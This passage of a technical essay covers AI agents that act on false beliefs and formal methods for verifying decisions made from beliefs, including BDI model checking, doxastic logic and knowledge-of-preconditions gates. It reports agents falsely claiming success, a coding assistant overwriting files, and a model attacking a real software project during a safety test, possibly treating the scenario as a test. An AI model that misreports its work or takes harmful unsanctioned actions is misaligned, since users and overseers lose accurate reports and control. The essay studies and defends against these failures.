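The rewritten history contained the correct value, which the model could have copied into the grid, but the model still did worse than when the error was visible. It may have treated the slot as finished and not returned to it. However, most of the loss was in other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain that part. The helpful note also differed from the rewritten entry in more than its truth, because it came as a user message and made clear that work remained.

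The second experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The researchers froze runs just after the agent changed a database. They varied whether the tool's receipt reported success or failure and, separately, whether the change was actually in the database. The table gives the share of tasks the two models then completed, over 1,040 continuations.

| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
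|---|---|---|
| **Change absent** | 28% | 45% |
| **Change present** | 49% | 38% |

Both kinds of false receipt lowered the success rate. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, and the same pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight models tested in total. Part of the pattern may be due to wording, because only the failure receipt included an explicit statement of whether any data had changed.

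The most worrying result for a refund assistant is in the lower right cell. In tasks where the agent had added a row to a database, a false failure receipt led Claude Sonnet 5 to add the row again in 51.25% of continuations, compared with 3.75% with a true receipt. If the row were a refund, the shop would pay twice, and a gate that counted only refunds with a success receipt would miss the first payment.

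The researchers created these disagreements deliberately, so the percentages do not measure how often they occur in practice. In the AppWorld runs used as starting points, all 72 successful writes had taken effect. False beliefs arose on their own in the grid benchmark, where 393 (37%) of the 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished ended with a wrong value that the agent's receipt had confirmed as set. Checking receipts against the database would not find these errors, because the tool had stored exactly what the agent asked for.

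### Files lost through ordinary commands

In July 2025, a user appears to have lost almost all the files in a batch because a coding assistant held a false belief about a folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's assistant of that name misinterpreted a failed command to create the folder, then moved files into it as though it existed.

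When a move command names a destination folder that does not exist, the system may treat the name as a new name for the file. Slashdot, quoting an account of the incident, explains that each file therefore overwrote the one before it, and only the last survived. The AI Incident Database says attempts to reverse the damage reportedly failed, and it links to Gupta's report and what is said to be the full session log. The assistant wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". This guess comes from the same model that had misread the situation, but it fits the way the files were lost.

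Moving a file is a routine operation for a coding assistant. A gate that blocked delete commands would have allowed all of these moves, and so would a gate that kept the assistant inside an approved workspace, if the files and destination were in it. A rule that allowed a move only if the destination folder existed would have prevented the loss, but only if the gate checked the disk itself instead of relying on the assistant's belief that the folder existed.

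### False reports of success

An agent can also do harm by stopping too early. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, an agent's report that it has completed a task when it has not. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no such refund. The customer may stop pursuing the claim, believing the money is on its way. R1 to R3 do not cover such messages.

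Advani examined 9,876 recorded τ²-bench runs by eight models, and 1,730 of the runs failed. A text search classified the closing messages of the failed runs as false success, honest failure or unclear. A manual check of 200 of these messages agreed with the search on 91.5% of them.

False success accounted for 616 failures, which is 36% of all failures and about 6% of all runs. Its share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was trained to reason at length before it answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

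False success made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This suggests that independent checks help, although Advani cautions that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

To avoid relying on the wording of messages, Advani also studied AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had recorded success. This figure excludes agent designs that always recorded success.

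Having another language model review the runs helped little. The reviewers tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of completion. When each method was limited to flagging 10% of the τ²-bench runs for human inspection, the best reviewer found 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples found 72%, but half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the environment.

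### Being told a fact and believing it

Accurate information does not necessarily prevent harm either. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model attacked a real software project, although the Institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

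This may be a case of an agent doing harm despite a true belief, but the model may not have believed what it was told. If it took the whole scenario for a test, it may have taken the statement about a real person as part of that test. This possibility is hard to dismiss because newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were being tested. The model's separate answer about harm shows how it judged such an attack, but not whether it believed the target was real during the run.

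The log of an attack can look the same whether the agent believed its target was real or simulated. A gate that confined the agent's actions to the test's own network would have blocked the attack in either case.

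## Checking an agent's decisions against its own beliefs

The gate that paid for Ana's boots made a sensible decision based on a false record. An engineer could try to prove that the gate's beliefs are always true, or only that its decisions are sensible given its beliefs. Both proofs need formulas that can express beliefs. Researchers developed such formulas, and tools to check them, for robots, satellites and aircraft.

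### Operators for knowledge and belief

In logic, `K p` means that a component knows p, and `B p` means that it believes p. The standard definitions use *possible worlds*, which are alternative ways the whole situation could be:

- `K p` is true if p is true in every world that the component cannot tell apart from the actual one.
- `B p` is true if p is true in every world that the component considers possible.

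`K p` is true when p is true in every world the component cannot distinguish from the actual one. The actual world is always one of these, so knowledge implies truth. Belief does not, because the actual world may not be among the worlds the component considers possible.

Suppose the gate's only evidence is a database entry that lists the boots as arrived. In one world with that entry, the boots are in the warehouse. In another, a clerk scanned someone else's box and the boots are still in Ana's flat. The gate has the same evidence in both worlds, so it does not know that the boots have arrived, even if they have. If it ignores the possibility of a wrong scan, it believes they have arrived, which is false in the second world.

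A component's knowledge also depends on which worlds the engineers put in the model. If they left out scanning errors, the gate would "know" that every listed parcel had arrived. Rakow (2023) makes a similar point about self-driving cars in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A car may treat stored information, such as a traffic jam ahead, as knowledge, but this is firm belief because the car has no direct access to the truth.

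### Correct belief as a safety property

A component has correct beliefs about p if this formula is true of every execution:

`G (B p → p)`

The formula means that whenever the component believes p, p is true. If the component is a gate that takes its beliefs about parcels from the database, the formula is Assumption A, that every parcel listed as arrived has arrived.

The formula has the form of a safety property when p concerns the present or the past. If an execution violates it, then at some step the component believes p and p is false. The steps up to and including that one are a bad prefix, because a later correction cannot change what was true then. If p were "the boots will eventually arrive", no finite prefix could refute the belief, and the formula would be a liveness property.

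The converse of correct belief, `G (p → B p)`, is a separate requirement that a component believe `p` whenever `p` is true. The braking software in Warsaw had correct belief in that it never took the aircraft to be on the ground while it was flying, but it violated the converse when it failed for nine seconds to recognize that the aircraft had landed. For most facts, neither formula is needed. In Rakow's example, a car at a pedestrian crossing needs to recognize that people want to cross but can ignore the color of their shirts. The number of people matters only if the car is also meant to save time and might take a detour.

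Although correct belief is a safety property, a gate cannot enforce it without observing p. Two executions can have the same messages, records, beliefs and proposed actions, even though the boots are in the warehouse in one and in Ana's flat in the other. The gate receives the same information in both, so it makes the same decisions. If it allows the false belief in the second execution, it is not sound. If it prevents that belief, it also intervenes in the first execution, where the belief is true, so it is not transparent.

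Observing p may still not be enough, because a gate can only block tool calls, and p can become false without one. For example, if somebody steals the boots from the warehouse, the belief that they are there becomes false.

### Replacing the world with the agent's beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid this problem by checking `G B ¬bad`, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, instead of `G ¬bad`, which means that nothing bad ever happens. They paraphrase `G B ¬bad` as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is a weaker condition, because an agent with no belief either way satisfies the paraphrase and violates the formula.

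R3 has a version of this kind, `G ∀i (refund(i) → B arrived(i))`, which allows a refund only when the gate believes the parcel has arrived. If the gate's beliefs are the database entries, this formula is R3 read as a rule about the record. If the gate's beliefs about arrivals are also correct, then R3 holds as a rule about the parcel itself.

The method applies to agents that have a separate decision program. In a satellite, for example, conventional control software adjusts the thrusters, while the decision program chooses where to go and how to handle a fault. Such programs often follow the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model. They store beliefs, goals and plans, and the agent can use a plan only if its beliefs meet that plan's condition. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give the example of an agent that wants to eat. If it believes it has money and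 no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop. It then buys food, goes home, eats and adds "eaten" to its beliefs.

To verify a decision program, Dennis and colleagues first list every perception it could receive. A *model checker*, a tool that explores all possible runs of a program, then tries every combination of them. If any run violates the formula, the tool returns that run as a counterexample. This resembles treating a language model's choices as arbitrary, except that here the decision program is known and its inputs are arbitrary. The checker runs the agent's actual code, so nobody has to write a separate model of it.

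### A robot searching for a buried person

In one scenario, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried under rubble. Its sensors can detect the person only from the same square. The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it may leave, and it keeps choosing unchecked squares until it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

The only perception that matters is whether the robot sees a person. Each time the program asks for its perceptions, the checker explores both answers. Dennis and colleagues verified two properties, among others:

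- Whenever the robot believes that it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
- If the robot never believes that it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares it eventually believes that it is there.

Neither property depends on the actual location of the robot or the person. When the program sends the robot to a new square, it adds the belief that the robot is at that square before issuing the command to move. A robot with jammed wheels would therefore stay on the first square but come to believe that it had visited all nine. Both properties would hold even though the person was still under the rubble.

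To reach a conclusion about the rescue itself, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about the world:

- **Sensors:** the robot believes that it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- **Movement:** the robot believes that it is at a square exactly when it is there.
- **Person:** the person stays in one square.

They then prove that the robot eventually finds the person, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes that it sees the person. The argument has two cases:

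1. Suppose the robot at some point believes that it sees a person. By the assumption about sensors, the two are in the same square, so the robot has found the person.
2. Suppose it never believes this. By the second verified property, it eventually believes that it is at the person's square. By the assumption about movement, it really is there. The sensors must then make it believe that it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition, so this case cannot occur.

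An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the nine squares. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays put, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

The assumptions about sensors and movement have two directions, one of which is that the agent's beliefs are correct. Dennis and colleagues did not check these assumptions, and could not have checked them by examining the decision program.

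### Satellites and cars

The second scenario used satellite control code that engineers had written without verification in mind. The satellites had to move into formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster broke. Model checking revealed gaps that simulation and physical tests had missed. For instance, the program had no suitable plan if a newly broken thruster was reported after the program had abandoned the maneuver, or if a thruster broke again after a repair. The developers added plans for these cases.

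The satellite tests also show how fast the work grows. The properties in the table differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| Thruster failures that the checker considered | States explored | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

In an interview, Michael Fisher said that the aim is to keep the decision program as small as possible (Muehlhauser 2014, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*). The rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but the methods for proving things about them do not scale as well.

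The third scenario, a car with adaptive cruise control, connects a result about beliefs to a proof about physical motion. Other researchers had already proved that cars in a lane do not collide if each accelerates freely only when its distance to the car in front is safe according to a formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote a decision program with extra goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and verified `G (accelerate → B safe)`. This means that even when pursuing those goals, the program accelerates only if it believes it is safe to do so. The result carries over to real cars only if the software that supplies the belief "safe" calculates it correctly, which they assume.

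### Why the guarantee stops at decisions

Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects". One reason for this restriction is that nobody has an exact model of the real world, so any proof about outcomes depends on simplifications. If engineers build those into a large executable model, the people who rely on the proof may never notice them. In the rescue example, by contrast, the theorem includes the assumption that the person does not move.

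Fisher, Dennis and Webster also justify this check by how people judge each other. We generally consider that a person has acted safely if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. By the same standard, an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option differs from one that chooses it because its beliefs about the world are wrong. They call the second agent "innocent", and they think the most crucial part of verification is proving that an agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe.

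This distinction helps an investigator decide whether to repair the sensors or the decision program, but it does not help the person under the rubble. An agent with false beliefs can satisfy every belief-relative property and still do harm, as the robot with jammed wheels does. Stating the assumptions explicitly is a good answer to the charge that the method hides this problem, but someone still has to establish that they are true. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sensors are usually right only with some probability, and they hope to extend the method to handle probabilities. For example, if the sensors and the actions each worked 98% of the time, a proof might show that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe that it is in a bad state, though this would still be a result about the agent's beliefs.

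A cruise controller could satisfy `G (accelerate → B safe)` on every run, however close the next car was, by adding "safe" to its own beliefs just before it accelerated. In the verified program, only the layer that processes sensor data can add "safe". How informative such a property is therefore depends on the rules about which parts of the program can add the belief.

### A pilot with an imperfect altimeter

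Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, put beliefs and physical motion into a single formula. "Doxastic" means "concerning belief", and cyber-physical systems are software-controlled machines such as aircraft. They cite three air crashes in which failed sensors gave the pilots false beliefs and 574 people died. They extend dynamic logic so that control depends on what the pilot believes, while the safety condition is about the aircraft.

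In a small version of their example, h is the aircraft's true altitude in thousands of feet, r is the altitude that the pilot perceives, and e is the largest possible error of the altimeter. The program repeats three parts:

- observe: `L(r := * ; ((r − h)² ≤ e²)?)`
- control: `(B(r − e > 1)? ; v := −1) ∪ (v := 1)`
- fly: the altitude changes at speed v for at most one second

The new element is the *learning operator* L. It runs the program in brackets in every world the pilot considers possible, and the resulting worlds become the pilot's new set of possible worlds. This changes the pilot's beliefs but not the aircraft. Here the program replaces the old value of r with any value, then keeps only the worlds in which r is within e of the true altitude.

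In the control part, the aircraft may always climb at 1,000 feet per second. It may descend at that speed only if the pilot believes that it is above 1,000 feet even allowing for the worst error. Suppose the error is at most 100 feet. At a true altitude of 1,500 feet, the perceived altitude lies between 1,400 and 1,600 feet across the possible worlds. Subtracting 100 from the lowest value leaves 1,300, so the pilot may descend. At 1,150 feet, the same calculation gives 950, so the pilot has to climb.

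The safety formula is `h > 0 → [(observe ; control ; fly)*] h > 0`, which means that an aircraft that starts above the ground stays above it. The proof uses h > 0 as an invariant. Climbing clearly preserves it, and the argument for descending is short:

1. After observing, the pilot believes that r is within e of h, and therefore that h ≥ r − e.
2. The pilot descends only while believing that r − e > 1.
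3. Together, these give the belief that h > 1.
4. In this logic, h has its actual value in all of the pilot's possible worlds, because only r varies between them. The belief that h > 1 is therefore true exactly when h > 1.
5. One second of descent costs at most 1,000 feet, so the aircraft stays above the ground.

Step 4 infers a fact from a belief, a step that the method of Dennis and colleagues leaves to separate assumptions. Here the assumption is part of the observation program, which compares the perceived altitude with the true one and discards every world where they differ by more than e. If the altimeter stuck at 5,000 feet, this program would no longer describe the altimeter, and the proof would not apply. Martins and colleagues note that when perception is not tied to reality in this way, safety may have to depend on very cautious actions, such as flying straight and level.

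The full proof in their paper uses a one-sided bound, under which the perceived altitude can be too high by less than e but too low by any amount. This bound is enough for safety, but taken literally, it means the pilot cannot rule out arbitrarily low values of r. The test for descending therefore never succeeds, and the aircraft only climbs. This problem is not visible from the proof of safety, as with an assistant that never issues refunds.

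Engineers could also prove the simple example in dynamic logic without beliefs, by treating r as an ordinary variable that takes an arbitrary value within the bound, but Martins and colleagues explain why this does not work in general. A formula with a diamond, such as "the aircraft can reach its cruising altitude", requires only one successful run, so a single lucky reading could make it true even if it fails in other worlds the pilot considers possible. The translation is also error-prone, because a test of what the pilot believes has to subtract the error, while a test of what the pilot merely considers possible has to add it. The semantics of the belief operators handles this difference automatically.

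### Programs that test degrees of belief

Martins and colleagues treat belief as yes-or-no, but a robot may be 50% or 99% sure of its position. Belle and Levesque (2015) proposed *belief programs*, which can test such degrees of belief. *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) defines a logic for stating what these programs should achieve and examines when a computer can check whether they do.

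Their example is a robot that looks for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2, and the robot is certain that it starts at position 0. It repeatedly chooses between two actions until it is certain that it has reached position 2. It can try to move one unit east, which moves it one or two units with equal probability, but it can't tell which. Or it can use a sensor that accurately reports whether the coffee is at its current position. After one move, the robot gives positions 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each. If the sensor then detects coffee, the robot's belief that it is at position 2 rises to 100%.

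One property requires the robot to have at least a 50% probability of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. From position 0, moving and then sensing achieves exactly 50%. The program still fails because the property must hold for every way of making the choices, including sensing twice without moving.

The program also fails because the robot may be wrong about where it starts. The specification only limits the true starting position to 0 or lower. Suppose the robot starts at −1, moves one unit and senses no coffee. It rules out position 2 and becomes certain that it is at position 1, although it is actually at 0. The framework can represent this false certainty, but it requires the robot to have the right model of how its actions and sensors behave. Otherwise the sensor could return a result that the robot considers impossible, which would make the robot's beliefs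 inconsistent.

Liu and Lakemeyer prove that no algorithm can check all such properties for all belief programs, even under strict limits on the actions:

| May an action's probabilities depend on the current state? | May its effects depend on the current state? | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Unknown |

The proofs use *probabilistic automata*, machines that change state at random as they read letters. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether some sequence of letters brings it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. Liu and Lakemeyer turn each letter into an action, so that the robot's degrees of belief match the machine's probabilities after every step. An algorithm that could determine whether the robot's belief in an accepting state always stays below a threshold would also solve the automaton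 problem.

The problem becomes decidable for properties with a step limit, such as "within two steps", as long as no probability statement contains another. The limit leaves finitely many action sequences to examine. There may still be infinitely many starting worlds, but they fall into finitely many groups whose members agree on every condition that matters. For the coffee robot, the groups are position 0, position −1 and everything below −1. Existing model checkers can then examine one finite model for each group.

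Given these results, a company could not expect one tool to answer every question of the form "will the agent ever become sure of this?" A proof about a particular program may still be possible, since that program may have a convenient invariant.

### What a language model lacks

In the programs that Dennis and colleagues check, an agent's beliefs are a set of formulas in memory, and `B p` is true if p follows from that set by the rules of the programming language. The checker can read the set after every step, and the agent's plans determine which actions each set allows.

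A language model has no such set. Its prompt may contain the sentence "the boots have arrived", but the model can ignore it, misread it or act on something learned in training. Methods for eliciting a model's beliefs produce estimates, and estimating a belief is not enough if the action does not depend on that belief. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, changing a model's internal judgment that an action should be blocked barely affected its preference for that action. In such a case, a formula like `G (refund(i) → B arrived(i))` would relate the refund to a belief that did little to cause it.

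The number of possible inputs is also a problem. The satellite program received a handful of perceptions with a few possible values each, and checking every combination of thruster failures still took over an hour. A customer can write anything to a refund assistant, so there are too many possible perceptions to check each one.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster observed in 2013 that systems controlled by neural networks can act autonomously, but often for opaque reasons. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) respond in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* with a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A program with explicit beliefs makes the main decisions, and neural networks do narrower tasks, such as classifying images. If the robot avoids a route, an engineer can trace the decision to the belief that an obstacle is in the way, and that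 belief to the sensor data.

A refund assistant reverses this division, because the language model chooses what to do. The shop could still give its gate an explicit store of beliefs about parcels and check the gate's program against every combination of stored beliefs and proposed actions. Fisher suggested something similar in the interview with Muehlhauser, where he described a "governor", a further decision-making agent that assesses a robot's proposed actions. Checking the gate would establish that it never allows a refund unless its store contains the belief that the item has arrived, but would not constrain what the language model believes about that item.

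## What must be known before an irreversible action

A gate that allows a refund only when it believes the item has arrived can allow a refund for boots that are still in Ana's flat. For R3 to hold for the parcel itself, the gate must know that the item has arrived, not merely believe it. This follows from a general theorem about acting on incomplete information.

### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

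If a condition must hold for an agent to act, the agent must also know that it holds. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle and illustrates it with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it does not pay her. The bank's rule mentions only the customer's balance, but a machine that paid Alice without a connection would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it has the same information in both cases.

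The theorem needs a few definitions:

- A *run* is one possible execution. It gives the state of the whole system at each moment, and engineers model a system as the set of all its possible runs.
- An agent's *local state* is the information it can use to choose its next action, such as the contents of its memory.
- An agent *knows* p at some moment if p is true at every moment, in any run, at which the agent has the same local state.
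- A condition p is *necessary* for an action if p is true whenever the agent performs that action, in every run.
- An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. Despite the name, this doesn't require awareness.

The theorem states that if p is necessary for a conscious action, then knowing p is necessary for it too. The proof is by contradiction:

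1. Suppose that p is necessary for the action, but the agent at some moment performs the action without knowing p.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is another moment at which the agent has the same local state and p is false.
3. Because the action is conscious, the agent performs it at that moment as well.
4. The agent has then performed the action while p was false, so p was not necessary after all.

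The proof makes no assumptions about timing, the network or the kind of action. The agent also doesn't need to be able to reason about its knowledge. Moses says, for example, that a lamp's switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is not lit. Under the principle, engineers therefore have to get the necessary information to the component that acts and make sure that the component detects when it has that information.

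### What the principle requires for R3

Suppose the shop's gate is a deterministic program whose local state contains the planner's proposal, the log and the records it has read. Refunding an item is then a conscious action of the gate. For the parcel, R3 makes arrived(i) a necessary condition for refunding item i. By the theorem, a gate that satisfies R3 in every modelled run must know at each refund that the item has arrived. Conversely, a gate that knows this at each refund in every modelled run satisfies R3, because whatever a component knows is true.

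The theorem does not require the planner to know anything about the parcel. A refund is not a conscious action of the planner, because whether the same prompt and proposal lead to a refund depends on the gate. Proposing a refund may be a conscious action, but R3 does not make the parcel's arrival a necessary condition for a proposal. The planner can therefore believe every customer without putting R3 at risk.

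What counts as known at the gate still depends on which faults the engineers model. If the model includes runs with a wrong scan, a gate that relies on the scan alone must either block the refund or break R3 in some run. The shop could provide better evidence, for example by having a second clerk open the box. If the engineers instead leave scanning errors out of the model, they rely on assumption A, and an unmodelled fault can defeat the guarantee even though the proof is correct.

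Allowing for another kind of fault in the model can reduce what agents know, and redundancy can restore that knowledge. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) studies what an agent can learn from not receiving a message, assuming that agents share a clock, every message arrives within a fixed time, and agents may crash.

Suppose the shop's inspection desk alerts the gate within an hour if a returned box is empty, unless the desk's computer has crashed. If the computer never fails, the gate can conclude after an hour without an alert that the box is not empty. If the computer can crash, the gate can conclude only that the computer has crashed or the box is not empty. If several desks inspect the same box, at most f of their computers can crash, and more than f desks send no alert within the hour, then at least one of those desks had a working computer.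 The gate can therefore again conclude that the box is not empty. This reasoning does not hold if a computer can keep running and report the wrong result.

### Rules that must hold with high probability

A shop might accept a small number of wrong refunds. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) extends the principle to rules that require a condition to be true with at least a given probability when an agent acts. It defines an agent's degree of belief in a condition as the condition's probability given the agent's local state.

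In one example, Alice and Bob try to perform an action called "firing" at the same moment, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Whenever Alice fires, Bob must fire too with a probability of at least 95%. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he fires if he receives at least one, which has a probability of 99%. Bob also sends back "yes" or "no", but Alice fires whatever he answers.

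| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 89.1% | 100% |
| Nothing | 10.0% | 99% |
| "No" | 0.9% | 0% |

The system satisfies the rule, although Alice sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob will not. Her average belief, weighted by the probabilities in the table, is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability that Bob fires when Alice does. Zamir and Moses prove that the two numbers are equal whenever an independence condition holds. A rule with a 95% threshold therefore requires an average belief of at least 95%, but not a belief of 95% on every occasion. If Alice did not fire after a "no", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise to about 99.9%.

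An agent can satisfy such a rule even when its belief almost never reaches the threshold. Suppose the shop refunds 100 listed parcels, of which 95 have arrived. For one of the 95, a clerk's note proves the arrival, so the gate's belief is 100%. The gate has the same information about each of the other 99, of which 94 have arrived, so its belief for each is just under 95%. The refunds meet a 95% rule, but the gate's belief reaches 95% for only one parcel in 100. A similar construction by Zamir and Moses can make this share arbitrarily small.

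Stricter rules leave less room for such cases. If the condition is true with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent's belief in it is at least 1 − ε. This follows because the agent's doubt, which is 1 minus its belief, averages at most ε². If the doubt exceeded ε in more than a fraction ε of cases, the average would be greater than ε². For a shop that allows one wrong refund in 10,000, ε is 0.01, so in at least 99% of refunds the gate must assign a probability of at least 99% to the item having arrived. Zamir and Moses call this "probably approximately knowing".

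The independence condition requires that, given the agent's local state, a claim is equally likely to be true whether or not the agent acts. It can fail if the agent acts at random. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to act is 50% sure beforehand of the claim that it will not act, but that claim is false whenever it acts. The independence condition always holds if a deterministic gate decides whether the agent acts, or if the claim is about the past or present, such as whether a parcel has arrived.

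These results assume that every event in the model has a probability. If a planner is modelled as choosing arbitrarily, its choices have no probabilities, and neither do a fraudster's. The equality still holds for each fixed way they might behave, but the probabilities can depend on which way that is.

### A lunar rover with an untrusted planner

If an action could cause damage that nobody on site can repair, engineers may want the gate to confirm each precondition before allowing it, even if that takes extra measurements. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, built such a gate for a simulated rover that uses a language model as its planner and maintains an outpost near the Moon's south pole.

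In one mission, a power unit has shut down because one of its modules has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare does not work. The only usable modules are in units that are still switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to obtain, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

Huang and colleagues count an action as irreversible if no series of reversible actions can restore the earlier state. The rover's two irreversible actions are removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination.

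The gate's information comes from three sources, which it treats differently:

- **Trusted facts**, such as surveyed positions and routes, are part of its knowledge from the start.
- **The inventory record** may be wrong in any or all of its entries. The planner receives the entries as assumptions to work with, but the gate never adds them to its knowledge.
- **Measurements** are the only way to add to the gate's knowledge during a mission.

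The gate marks each proposition as true, false or unknown. After an action, sensors check whether each intended effect occurred, and the result is "verified", "refuted" or "unverified". For example, if the camera cannot see the shelf on which the rover has just placed an item, a yes-or-no result would be a guess. The result is therefore "unverified", and the gate marks the item's position as unknown, even if it was known before.

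Whether the gate allows an action depends on its preconditions:

| Precondition | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | allow | allow |
| Unknown | allow one attempt | withhold and measure |
| Known to be false | block | block |

The rules differ because the consequences of a mistake differ. If the rover reaches for a spare in an empty slot, it loses a few seconds and learns that the slot is empty. A refund assistant could use the same distinction. The planner could prepare a payment assuming the database is right, and a clerk would open the box only when the money was about to be sent.

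When the gate withholds an irreversible action, it calculates the quickest set of measurements that would settle all the unknown preconditions in time. Reading an item's serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. Identifying an item the rover is already holding takes 153.6 seconds, because the rover has to put it down, read the plate and pick it up again. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds, and the rover must send it early enough to receive the reply before Earth sets.

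Permission from Earth is a precondition that the rover can settle only by asking Earth, so the gate needs no separate rule for human approval. If no set of measurements can settle every precondition in time, the rover stops and reports which action it could not safely take.

The gate reports success only when measurements show that the rover has reached its goal, so the planner cannot end a mission with a false success report. The same rule can leave a real success unreported, as in one run where the rover had finished its task but the sensors could not confirm it.

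### The soundness theorem and its proof

Huang and colleagues prove that whenever the rover starts an irreversible action, all of that action's preconditions are true. The theorem holds for any planner and any inventory record, provided that four assumptions hold:

- The trusted facts are true at the start.
- Each action changes only the propositions listed as its effects, and measurements change nothing.
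- Propositions that can change without the rover's involvement, such as a breaker tripping, are all ones that the rover monitors. None of them changes between the last reading and the start of the next action.
- Whenever a measurement gives a definite result, the result is correct.

The proof uses the invariant that everything the gate marks as true or false really is so:

1. At the start, the gate has marked only the trusted facts, which are true.
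2. A measurement adds only correct values.
3. After an action, "verified" and "refuted" are correct, and "unverified" leads to the mark "unknown", which makes no claim. The action leaves all other propositions unchanged.
4. The gate reads the monitored propositions again immediately before each check and each action, so its marks for them are up to date.
5. The gate allows an irreversible action only if it has marked every precondition as true. By the invariant, they are all true.

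Like the proofs that treat the planner as an arbitrary choice, this argument does not depend on the planner's text. Moses's theorem adds that a deterministic gate must know that each precondition holds. Huang and colleagues also calculate a minimum time that any equally safe gate working from such marks must spend on measurements to settle unknown preconditions. Their gate spent exactly that minimum in 17 of 19 cases in the full simulation.

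The theorem covers only the actions that engineers have classified as irreversible, and only the preconditions they have listed. The system treats ordinary picking and placing as reversible because the classification assumes that actions work as intended. In five runs with this gate, the rover dropped an item and had no means of picking it up from the ground, which made the result irreversible.

### Results in simulation

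Huang and colleagues compared their rule with two rules based on older planning systems. They first ran simplified trials in which a search program replaced the language model and random sampling replaced the physical simulation. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and at least one of its preconditions was false. The table gives the results of 21,000 trials per rule, all with correct measurements. The time figures come from 27 runs per rule in a full physical simulation and compare each run with the fastest successful run of the same mission.

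| Rule | Reversible actions | Irreversible actions | Trials with a hazardous action | Median relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | nothing known false | nothing known false | about 7% | 1.13 |
| K-replanner | everything known true | everything known true | 0 | 1.50 |
| Huang and colleagues | nothing known false | everything known true | 0 | 1.10 |

In the most extreme trials, every plan with an irreversible action was faulty, or every inventory entry was false. The theorem's assumptions held in every trial, so the new rule's result of zero mainly confirms that the software implements the rule correctly. The FF-Replan result is more informative because it shows how often the stricter condition made a difference.

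A rule that allows any action whose preconditions are not known to be false also allows every action whose preconditions nobody has checked. Most of FF-Replan's errors involved unchecked preconditions. A hazardous action occurred in 2,033 of its trials, counting those with measurement errors. In 1,405 of these, the false precondition had not been checked. In 616, an inconclusive measurement had left it unknown, and a false inventory entry was the source in only 12.

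In 28,000 further trials per rule, the repair needed permission from Earth, which refused about half of the requests. With the new gate, the rover never removed the module before permission arrived, while under FF-Replan it removed the module before the reply in all but one trial.

The full simulation used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model, as the planner. In 58 runs with the new gate, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unknown precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more. The gate withheld all 23, and no run contained a hazardous action. Under FF-Replan, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of these, it handed over cargo at a stand already occupied, and the cargo fell. In the other two, it removed a module from a live unit without permission.

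The researchers also tested what happens when measurements are wrong:

| Share of measurements that are wrong | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0 of 5,000 |
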